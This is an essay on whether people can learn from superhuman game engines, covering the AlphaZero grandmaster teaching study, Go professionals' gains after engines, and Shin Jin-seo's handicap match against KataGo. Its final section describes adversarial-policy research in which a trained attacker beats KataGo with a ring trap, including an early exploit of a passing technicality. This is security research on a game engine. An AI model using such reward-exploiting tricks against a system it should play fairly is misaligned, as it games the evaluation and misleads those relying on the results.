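Conversation may be a better way to teach a concept. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can now explain their reasoning in English, which makes it easier to learn from superhuman ones. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model teach a superhuman chess concept by giving examples and quizzing the person to find gaps in their understanding. The person would then predict whether the concept applies to new positions.

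This would test why a player chose a move, which the AlphaZero study did not. Schut and colleagues scored the grandmasters on whether they found AlphaZero's move, and a strong player can find that move for a different reason.

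## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

After testing their concepts on neural networks, Schut and colleagues tried to teach them to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik is a former world champion and Hou a former women's world champion. Vachier-Lagrave has held the world title in blitz, a very fast form of chess, and Gukesh became world champion in 2024, after the experiment. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero well because he had co-written the study that looked for familiar concepts in its network.

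### How the lessons worked

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts. They first had two hours to work on four puzzles per concept, and wrote down their moves and thoughts. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they had two hours for four new puzzles on each concept. They worked at home. A player with three concepts had about ten minutes per puzzle and five minutes per solution.

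In the lesson, the players saw only AlphaZero's preferred line for each puzzle and a few alternatives from its search. Nobody named the concepts or labelled the puzzles, so the players had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson, so the later ones were no easier on average. But with only four puzzles per concept at each stage, one set could easily be harder than the other.

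An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues add that they marked a matching move wrong if the player's comments gave incorrect reasons for it. This rule catches some lucky guesses but relies on the graders' judgement. The preprint does not mention whether the graders knew which answers came from before the lesson.

### What the scores show

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
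|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four players improved, but nearly half of the total gain came from the one who had solved none of the first 12 puzzles. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player. That matches a final score of 7 out of 16, which the preprint's percentages imply, but the score in the published article is 7 out of 15.

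Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That would put the gain seven standard errors above zero and practically rule out chance. The average is correct, since the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error does not fit the published counts.

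A standard error across concepts depends on how much the gains differ from one concept to another. Here eight rises and two falls have to add up to 11 puzzles. The gains differ least if both falls are by one puzzle, five of the rises are by two and the other three are by one:

sum of squared gains = 5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 2 × 1² = 25

variance = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 ≈ 1.31

standard error = √(1.31/13) ≈ 0.32

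Any other combination that fits the counts gives a larger standard error, so the average gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The article's main text does not explain the 0.12. Dividing the variance by the 103 puzzles instead of the 13 concepts would give about 0.11, so a similar mistake may have produced the 0.12, but this is a guess.

A difference of 2.7 standard errors is fairly good evidence of improvement, because one that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the lesson had no effect. But this calculation uses the most favourable case and treats the concepts as independent, even though each player contributed several. A cruder test that only counts the 8 rises and 2 falls gives a probability of about 11%. The players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the size of the gain is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles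 out of four even in the favourable case.

### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

In one of the first puzzles, taken from the opening, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square, but AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, and the only difference from 9.Be3 is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

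This small difference makes a queen sacrifice possible. Suppose Black castles. White's knight captures a knight on d4, a black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes the pawn. Black then moves a knight to g4, which uncovers a bishop's attack on the queen. White leaves the queen where it is and captures the knight with the h-pawn. After Black takes the queen and White recaptures, White has a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen, which is two points less than the queen is worth by the usual count.

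But White's capture on g4 has opened the h-file, and the pawn on h6 makes Black's king vulnerable. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in this position but would be lost if the pawn were still on h7. Black can avoid the sacrifice. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges knights on f3, and White is only slightly better.

After seeing the lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" for more ordinary reasons. With the pawn on h7, Black can bring a knight to h5 and then push the f-pawn. With the pawn on h6 instead, this plan is less attractive and White's pawns have a target. The published comment does not mention the queen sacrifice.

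This player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. In one of the solved puzzles, White moves a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn, before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, Black moves a bishop to c6 to discourage a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, using tactical threats. Many strong chess moves fit that description, so it is hard to tell whether studying 9.Bg5 helped the player find either move.

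### A pawn move that the player rejected

Schut and colleagues also describe a grandmaster who apparently failed to learn the concept of playing for space when behind in material. Before the lesson, the player found AlphaZero's move in a position where White was a pawn down. In a later puzzle, the player rejected AlphaZero's move, 18.a4, because of the reply 18...Rc5, which tries to keep Black's extra material.

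In AlphaZero's line, the rook turns out to be badly placed on c5. White pushes the a-pawn twice more to weaken Black's pawns. If Black then mistakenly moves a bishop to f6, White's d-pawn advances to d4 and attacks the rook.

The commentators on AlphaGo's fifth game were right to trust an objection backed by a concrete reply. This grandmaster also had a concrete reply, but it did not refute the move if AlphaZero's line is sound. The grandmaster may have stopped calculating too early, or may have seen the position after 18...Rc5 clearly but valued the material too highly.

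According to the preprint, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the later puzzles and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues call this "overthinking" and suspect that the players fell back on more familiar strategies. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores understate how often the players thought of AlphaZero's move.

To convince an expert, an adviser therefore has to help them notice the right move and trust it. The lesson may have helped more with noticing. The players could list several candidate moves in order of preference, so the researchers could check whether AlphaZero's move appeared on more lists after the lesson. They have not released individual answers, for privacy reasons.

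### Whether AlphaZero's move was the only good one

A grandmaster could lose a point for a move as good as AlphaZero's, because Schut and colleagues did not require AlphaZero's move to be clearly better than the alternatives. That requirement would have left mostly tactical puzzles. To guard against bad puzzles, they kept a position only if AlphaZero's evaluation matched the results of games it played against itself from there, and if the predicted result stayed the same throughout the solution.

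"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" acknowledges that one puzzle was a poor choice because several other moves were also viable. In another puzzle, AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw by pushing a pawn to g4. A grandmaster called this "practically definitely a wrong move" because Black could keep playing without risk and hope for a mistake. Both choices lead to a draw against a perfect opponent, but the grandmaster's is better against a human.

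Puzzles like these make the scores noisier. A player can also score higher on them by learning AlphaZero's habits, such as not hurrying, in positions where those habits don't affect the result of the game.

Some of the ideas were also more familiar to the players than others. Before any lesson, the players found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles. In one position, a grandmaster chose a bishop sacrifice on h7 that leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero played a quiet pawn move to f3. The player called the sacrifice "too emotional" and judged AlphaZero's choice strong but still within a human perspective. In other positions, the players described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new" or "not natural". The grandmaster who faced the position with Qc1 missed that move and captured on h5.

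### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group, so the players might have improved without learning any of the concepts. By the time they reached the new puzzles, they had practised for two hours and seen that the natural move was often wrong. If a player's first choice matched AlphaZero's in 25% of puzzles and their second choice matched in another 45%, learning only to play the second choice would raise their score from 25% to 45%, which is close to the improvement in the study.

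Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves. They argue that priming should affect leading grandmasters less than weaker players, because leading grandmasters routinely look for ideas that aren't obvious. That is plausible, but the lesson gave the players a good idea of how many of these puzzles needed an unusual move, which they did not know at the start.

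*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess website Lichess, argues that the grandmasters may have understood the concepts but not calculated well enough. Strong players often recognise an idea but reject it because they miss one critical move later in the line. In the queen sacrifice, moving one pawn by one square decides whether White is better or lost, and even a player who understands how to provoke weaknesses has to calculate to see this.

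Another puzzle supports this argument. AlphaZero moved its queen to a1, and the grandmaster said afterwards that they would have worried about Black's attack on the kingside. AlphaZero had a tactical answer, starting with knight to e6, that the player found "quite hard to spot". The player seems to have understood the danger correctly but missed the tactic that dealt with it.

Poor calculation may explain many of the wrong answers, but it does not easily explain the improvement, since nobody gets much better at calculating after an hour of studying solutions. The players may have learned which moves deserved more of their time. It would be reasonable to call this learning a concept if they had learned to look for a particular kind of move in a particular kind of position, but it would be priming if they just looked longer at every quiet move.

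### A control that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would test each player on several concepts but give lessons on only half of them, chosen at random. Practice and priming should improve the scores on all the concepts, while learning a specific concept should mainly help with the ones in the lessons:

effect of learning the concepts = gain on taught concepts − gain on untaught concepts

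To test the role of calculation, the researchers could let some players enter any line during the final test and see AlphaZero's replies, but not its evaluations or preferred move. If the players lacked only calculation, this help should remove most of the difference between taught and untaught concepts. Other strong engines could play many games from the position after each answer, so that equally good moves would earn equal credit.

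The comparison would need many more players. If all of the 0.85-puzzle gain came from learning the concepts, researchers would need about 18 grandmasters, each tested on three or four concepts, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only half of the gain came from the concepts, they would need about 70. Both estimates assume that gains vary between concepts as little as the published counts allow.

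Most researchers couldn't recruit 70 players of this strength, but they could start with weaker ones. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles from the experiment. AlphaZero is proprietary, but Poupart has released code for finding concepts in Leela Chess Zero, and that code could help produce new puzzles.

### Later studies

No one seems to have directly replicated the result yet. Schut and colleagues call it a "proof of concept" and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. Others have been more confident, including *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, which describes the concepts as "successfully taught". Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include parts of the missing experiment, but they use easier material.

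In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers about forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving without exposing a more valuable one. When a participant made a mistake in practice, the program recommended a move. One group saw only the move. A second group also got an empty explanation as a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

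All three groups then solved new puzzles without help and were scored on speed and accuracy. The average score was 0.129 after useful explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Scores were significantly higher after useful explanations than after empty ones, but not significantly higher than after no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, so the result is fairly weak.

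The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how well they thought the program explained its moves. This is a reason to be cautious about the grandmasters' comments, which Schut and colleagues cite as a sign of understanding. Grandmasters are much better judges of chess than these participants were, but they can still admire a solution without being able to find the next one.

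In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had thirty university students play out puzzles with no help, with a solution from a chess manual, or with a description that OpenAI's o3 model wrote from an engine's analysis. An engine then scored each student by estimating their chance of winning from the final position, so students didn't have to find one particular move.

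When the opponent made the engine's preferred replies, the students averaged 0.45 without help, 0.57 with the manual and 0.60 with o3's descriptions. Cui and colleagues also tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one that the student handled worst. The averages fell to 0.44, 0.53 and 0.51. The o3 descriptions lost about half their benefit over no help when the opponent could leave the main line, perhaps because they explained the main line better than the alternatives.

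The students had a description of the puzzle in front of them, so this experiment does not show that they could apply the ideas elsewhere. But the scoring would suit a repeat of the grandmaster study, because a player who chose AlphaZero's move without understanding it would probably make a mistake after an unexpected reply.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether explanations of engine moves apply beyond the positions used to produce them. Language models wrote each explanation as a small program that checks for a pattern, such as a black pawn on d6. A good pattern had to appear in new positions where the engine's move kept its advantage, but not in those where the advantage was gone. When asked directly for patterns, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3%. It scored 30% when it proposed general patterns and a program then kept those more common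 in winning positions than in losing ones.

Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations without knowing their scores. They preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 61% of 232 choices, with a 95% range from just under 50% to 72%. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure was 78%. Press and Golubev measured preference, not learning, but their result suggests that strong players are only slightly more likely than chance to favour explanations that generalise.

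In the largest relevant experiment, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) gave 1,155 people a different kind of puzzle, in which they collected points by moving through networks. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards, but people tended to avoid the losses. A program trained on 1,000 networks found the strategy in minutes.

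The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three members of the first generation were machines. Each later player saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then solved the networks alone. Players did not know which members were machines, but 87% chose the highest scorer available.

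In 9 of the 15 groups that started with machines, some people in every later generation used the best strategy, even though only the first of those generations had learned directly from machines. In the 15 groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered it, and four others learned it from that person. Each network was new, so the players had to learn a general strategy rather than memorise a solution.

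This experiment had the control that the grandmaster study lacked, and it shows that a machine can teach people a correct strategy that initially looks wrong to them. But the strategy can be stated in one sentence, and about 30% to 50% of the people in the groups that started with machines described it in their own words. Brinkmann and colleagues also let learners see who had scored best before choosing whom to copy. A grandmaster considering 9.Bg5 has no such score to go by, and nobody has yet explained in a sentence when to play moves like it.

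## What professional players learned by studying engines

The four grandmasters had one hour with AlphaZero's solutions. Professional Go players have been able to study with superhuman engines at home since 2017. Their games show what they have learned from the engines, because the rules forbid consulting one during play.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo to the public. Leela became the first public program to surpass the best professionals after an update in February 2017, and Leela Zero and KataGo followed. Facebook AI (2019), whose open engine had beaten four leading professionals 20–0, concluded that even the best players made many suboptimal moves.

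### Better moves after 2016

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, they compared KataGo's estimate of the player's winning chances with its estimate for the move it preferred:

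quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move)

If the engine's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference of three percentage points. The average quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016.

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game departed from all previous games in their database. They subtracted the number of the first move that produced a new sequence from 60, so a game that became new at move 10 has a novelty of 50. This measure also rose after 2016, which means players were leaving known sequences earlier.

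The paper's figures give little support to its title's suggestion that novelty caused the improvement. Before 2016, the move that made a game new scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the move number. Other moves then improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, leaving the novel ones only slightly worse. Each game has only one such move among the 60, so its extra improvement of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 to the average, or 1% to 2% of the total gain. Leaving known sequences early might also have improved later moves, but this comparison doesn't test that.

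Players can also abandon old openings and all take up the same new ones. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity.

An earlier study by the same team, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), looks more closely at the period when engines became available. It used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, a professional's move lost an average of 2.47 percentage points of winning chances compared with the engine's top move. Afterwards the loss was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of 30.5%. Players also chose the engine's top move more often, and made about a third fewer errors that lost at least 10 points.

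The quality of professional Go players' moves stayed roughly level through 2016 and began to rise when Leela came out. This suggests that players gained more from having an engine they could consult than from reading about AlphaGo's victory. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because AlphaGo had played 60 fast online games against professionals only a few weeks before Leela's release, and players studied those games closely.

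Choi and colleagues did not know who used an engine or how much, so they compared groups whose use was likely to differ. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a weaker program, had no visible effect, which suggests that extra practice against a computer was not enough.

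Both studies use an engine to judge play, so game results provide a more independent check. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% in the next three years. But many of the younger players were in their teens or early twenties, and some would have overtaken the older players anyway. The stronger argument is that the engines beat every professional, so choosing moves more like the engines' probably made people better at Go.

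### Understanding or memorised openings

Professionals could have improved by understanding more or by memorising what engines play. To test for memorisation, Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still showed the improvement, as did replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose. Shin and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not be the whole explanation.

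In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale rejects all of these tests. Go players rarely memorise whole-board positions. They memorise joseki, standard sequences for one corner, and in the opening the corners hardly affect each other. Four familiar corners can easily make a board that nobody has seen before. In one of the writer's practice games, the position was new by move 7, but at move 36 both players had still played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

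The same objection applies to the other tests. According to tuesdaybornwhale, an early position often has more than ten moves that engines rate almost equally, and experts know many of them. So a player can memorise a good move that isn't KataGo's first choice, or a good answer to an opponent's second choice.

tuesdaybornwhale also points out that the improvement stops at about move 60. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, had found this in an earlier study, which is why the later one covered only 60 moves. A game usually lasts around 240 moves, and in the critic's experience the important decisions come mostly after the opening. If players had understood the engines' ideas, they should have played better there too.

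Choi and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern. Younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. If the two averages cover comparable games, the difference for the later moves alone is

(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

The younger players' extra gain after move 30 was about a tenth of their extra gain before it, as memorised openings would produce. This difference between age groups is weaker evidence of memorisation than the lack of improvement after move 60, because both groups could have improved equally later in the game.

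The scoring may also hide some improvement in the middle of the game. A mistake's effect on winning chances depends on how close the game is. On tuesdaybornwhale's computer, changing White's compensation for moving second from 7.5 points to 6.5 lowered White's winning chances on an empty board from 60% to 44%. The same one-point difference hardly matters once a player is 30 points ahead. The critic considers this harmless when comparing moves from the same stage of the game. But if professionals now make fewer mistakes in the opening, their games should be closer at move 60, and each later mistake will lower their winning chances more. Players could then lose fewer points on the board without improving their scores. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, so researchers could check this by measuring how many points each move loses.

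The evidence so far suggests that the measured gains came mainly from memorisation, though better judgement may have contributed. A player still has to decide which memorised sequence suits the rest of the board. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, thinks engines taught professionals that they can leave almost any standard sequence unfinished if another part of the board matters more. Morse also thinks top players now rely less on exact sequences and more on general principles in the opening. A good test of judgement would show players familiar corners in unfamiliar combinations and check whether they change their choice when the engine does.

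### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

One of the clearest changes in professional Go openings involves invading the corner at the 3-3 point, a move teachers used to tell pupils to avoid. Players often begin by taking the 4-4 point in a corner, four lines from each edge. A stone there faces the centre and leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally underneath it, and form a group that can't be captured.

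Suppose Black has a stone on the 4-4 point and White invades. Black blocks on one side, White extends along the other, and they continue until White has a small living group. White's territory is worth fewer than ten points. In return, Black gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

Teachers accepted invading the corner under Black's 4-4 stone late in the opening, when White might already have stones nearby to limit the wall Black gained in return. They thought that an earlier invasion gave away too much for a small corner, because the wall would help Black in every direction. Players therefore usually approached the 4-4 stone from the side and saved the invasion for later.

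AlphaGo invaded corners early in some of its online games around New Year 2017, and public engines soon recommended the same thing. They also changed the sequence that followed. In one common old version, White finished by pushing under Black's wall on the second line and connecting, and Black's replies to these two moves repaired gaps in the wall. AlphaGo skipped this exchange and immediately played elsewhere. White's corner was a little smaller, but Black's wall still had weaknesses that White could use later.

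Professionals adopted the 3-3 invasion within months. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, used it early in a game against AlphaGo in May 2017. Professionals had been wrong to rule the invasion out, but engines do not treat it as a refutation of the 4-4 point, and they often rate the old approach from the side about as highly.

The usual explanation now is that the corner territory is certain, while the wall is worth something only if Black can use it to surround territory or attack. White also gets the next move elsewhere and can play where the wall would have been most useful. On this account, teachers were right that a wall is useful on an empty board, but they overestimated how easily its owner could benefit from it.

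These reasons came after the engines' evaluation and may have been made up to fit it, but players can test them. For example, the invasion should become less attractive if Black already has a stone at a good distance along the side, where it would work well with the wall. A player can add that stone, guess how the engine's estimate will change, and check. Morse describes studying this way. He predicts that a change will gain half a point, finds that the engine rates it three points worse, and revises his theory.

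In *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World*, a Go teacher at Nordic Go Dojo notes that an engine shows a better move without giving the reason, and agrees with their own teacher that learning moves directly from it resembles memorising joseki. A list of good moves may not be enough, because different moves can suggest opposite lessons. With move 37, AlphaGo gave up territory on the side for influence in the centre, whereas an early 3-3 invasion takes territory and gives the opponent influence. A player who had concluded from move 37 that influence is worth more than previously thought would have been wrong about the 3-3 invasion.

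### AlphaZero's ideas in chess

Chess players had used strong engines for two decades when AlphaZero appeared, so its influence is harder to isolate. One idea people associate with it is advancing the rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board. Sadler and Regan give this advance a chapter in *Game Changer*, in the section on attacking the king.

White pushes the h-pawn toward the castled black king, to h4, h5 and sometimes h6. A pawn on h6 is often hard to remove and keeps the king off g7, so a check on the back row many moves later may be mate. If Black stops the pawn by moving the g- or h-pawn, this can leave permanent weaknesses. Beginners learn not to push the pawn too early because it takes several moves and can expose White's own king.

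The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied whether AlphaZero's ideas changed human play. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they treated AlphaZero's introduction as an outside shock to chess and found what they call the first causal evidence that a self-taught AI affects how people produce ideas. Such a study compares play before and after the shock, so it works best if nothing else changed at the same time.

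Leela Chess Zero brought AlphaZero's design to home computers in 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. A grandmaster who pushes the h-pawn today may have learned it from AlphaZero's published games, from an engine used in preparation, or from an opponent who had learned it in either way. All three would count as learning from machines, but only the first depends on AlphaZero itself.

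Advancing the rook's pawn was also an easy idea to accept, since the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen was known for it decades earlier and its purpose is clear once someone points out the trapped king. Counting these advances shows that players adopted the move, but researchers would need to check whether players push the pawn when it helps and not otherwise to show that they understood it.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

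In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had studied with engines since 2017. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the match as a chance to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help.

Shin Jin-seo won by two games to one, with two handicap stones. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omits the handicap and calls the contest a "3-hour match", although the second game alone took nearly five hours. The handicap changes the meaning of the result, because Shin, playing Black, had two stones on the board before White's first move, and White received only half a point in compensation. Morse puts Black's starting advantage at about 18.5 points.

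| Game | Result for Shin Jin-seo | Moves | Part of the 18.5-point lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 | All of it |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 or 299 | About 14 points |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | About 7 points |

The results come from three reports in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo: *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) for the first game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) for the second, and *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) for the third. 천 counts 290 moves in the second game, but *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) counts 299.

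KataGo gained ground in all three games, including the two it lost, but those gains may exaggerate the difference in skill. Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo deliberately gave up some of his lead in the third game to simplify the position.

The conditions favoured him in other ways too. According to 羊城晚报, he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The only figure for the hardware, four RTX 3090 graphics cards, comes from an automatically generated DoNews brief, *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*. The figure may be unreliable, because the brief also gives a different venue from the Korean reports.

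The organisers also left KataGo's handicap mode off. KataGo's developers trained this mode by pitting a copy that could search more against one that could search less. The stronger copy learned to choose complicated moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer badly. Without this mode, KataGo tends to play as if its opponent were as strong as itself, which is a poor way to recover from an 18-point deficit.

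The wins were still impressive, since Morse says that FineArt, another leading engine, wins about 90% of its fast online games against professionals who receive the same two stones. Three games at a much slower pace are too few to show how far Shin Jin-seo has closed the gap with engines, and they don't show how much of his success came from studying engines rather than from talent.

The second game does show one use of that learning. Shin Jin-seo chose the "flying dagger", a notoriously complicated joseki that fills a large part of the board. Black was far ahead, so using up space left KataGo fewer chances to catch up. Professionals had spent years studying the sequence with engines, and Morse says Shin played it perfectly from memory. Choosing it for this game also required him to understand what a player with a large lead needs.

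### Assuming that the engine has an answer

In the first game, KataGo's second stone, the third move of the game, approached a corner from unusually far away. Morse and Shin Jin-seo both knew a great deal about how KataGo works, but both drew the wrong conclusion from this move. Morse took it as a sign that handicap mode was on, and Shin similarly expected moves designed to exploit him instead of the best ones. Shin said afterwards that he had played too defensively at first and then too aggressively to make up for it. Handicap mode was off, though Morse still considers the move extremely unlikely for KataGo in its normal mode.

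The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) reports that when an engine starts a fight or leaves a threatened group undefended, its opponents feel almost certain that it has an answer ready. They avoid the fight and try to protect whatever lead the handicap gave them. Against another person, they would be more inclined to attack the group to see whether there was an answer.

A player who leaves a group alone because KataGo ignored it, without seeing how it would survive an attack, is deferring to the engine's record. This is usually sensible, because a professional who attacks every group that KataGo ignores will lose most of those fights. But the engine then benefits from its reputation as well as its moves, and a real oversight can go unpunished because nobody tests it. For much the same reason, Kasparov resigned a position against Deep Blue that was probably drawn.

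In the second game, Shin Jin-seo could not avoid the fight. He said that at one point he thought he would lose, then calmed down and found the right move. DoNews reported that an engine's estimate of his winning chances had fallen only to 89%. If that figure is right, he was much more afraid of KataGo's attack than the position justified.

Strong players don't always defer to engines when they have time to analyse. In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin Jin-seo has sometimes named KataGo's recommendation, called it an error and given a move he thinks is better. Morse thinks weaker players, by contrast, have become far too confident that a move is right because KataGo recommends it. Researchers could test what the best players have learned by collecting their objections, running much longer searches on each position with several engines, and counting how often the player was right.

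## When a superhuman Go program really is wrong

KataGo does not always have an answer. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker wins nearly every game against KataGo, but it ranked only around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, when the team let the public play it online.

KataGo learned by playing itself. The attacker instead played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would not make. It started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

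The team's first attacker had exploited a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules computers use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a mistake in KataGo's play on the board.

### How the ring trap works

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it, which the opponent must fill to capture it. Suppose White places a few stones that look too weak to survive, and Black surrounds them with a closed ring of connected stones. White then slowly builds a wall around the ring.

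The ring now has white stones on both sides and is running out of liberties. Black can still save it by capturing the small white group inside. KataGo, playing Black, moves elsewhere. White fills the last liberties and captures the whole ring.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, annotated a typical game for *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% within the first ten moves. The attacker started the small inside group at move 20 and the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin. The team thought someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

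More search makes the trap less reliable but does not remove it. With a few hundred search visits per move, KataGo is already stronger than any human.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With only 50 games, the 95% range for the last figure is about 58% to 84%.

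Pelrine learned the plan from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS online server, a version of KataGo that the team had no part in. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, and a professional with that advantage would almost never lose. *Human games*, a set of game records from the project, includes his wins against KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other people have since used the method to beat several more leading programs.

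A single scale of strength can't describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. If the attacker's Elo rating were low enough to account for its losses to amateurs, we would expect it to almost never beat KataGo.

### Why the network gets rings wrong

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation that luigi quotes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Wu thinks the network estimates a group's safety by doing something like walking along it in every direction and adding up its liberties. Every path along an ordinary group ends, but on a large ring the walk keeps going around and counts the same liberties again. After three laps, for example, a ring with four liberties would seem to have twelve.

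According to Wu, this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it fails, the ring is often safe anyway. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The change broke the ring but left the same player ahead and the same groups in danger, yet KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. A few parts of one layer also responded very differently to the two positions, though the team thinks the error may begin in an earlier layer.

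A participant in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on LessWrong, doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported the explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring. The paired positions support Wu's claim about large rings, but they don't show that the network counts by going around in circles, which is still a hypothesis.

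The search can correct the network only if it looks far enough ahead to reach a position where the danger is obvious. Until then, it is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring, because the network's values are falsely high.

The team tested this on the last position KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost to an early version of the attacker. KataGo had chosen the wrong move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

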